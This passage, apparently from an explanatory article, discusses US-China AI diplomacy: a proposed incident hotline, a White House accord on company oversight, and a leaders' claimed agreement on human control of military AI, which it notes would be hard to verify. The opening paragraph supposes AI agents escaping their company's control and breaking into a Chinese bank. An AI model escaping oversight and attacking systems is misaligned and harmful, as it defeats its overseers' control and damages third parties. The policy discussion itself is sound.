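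The channel could be useful even though neither side can verify the other's reports. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might think the US government had attacked it. A prompt call from Washington would give them another explanation, and Washington would have good reason to tell the truth. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow served a similar purpose by requiring each to tell the other at once about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But a government carrying out sabotage could also call and claim it was an accident. The channel would be most useful if the two sides had already shared enough technical detail about smaller incidents to recognise a genuine accident.

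On 29 September American technology leaders signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord might make American AI safer, which would benefit China too, but it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

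In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. In 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

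Bessent's version would be very hard to check. Whether a person takes part in a decision depends on software and on habits inside a command post, and an inspector who could see either would learn how the other side planned to fight. A state could also easily comply in name only, for example by giving an officer two seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by a machine.
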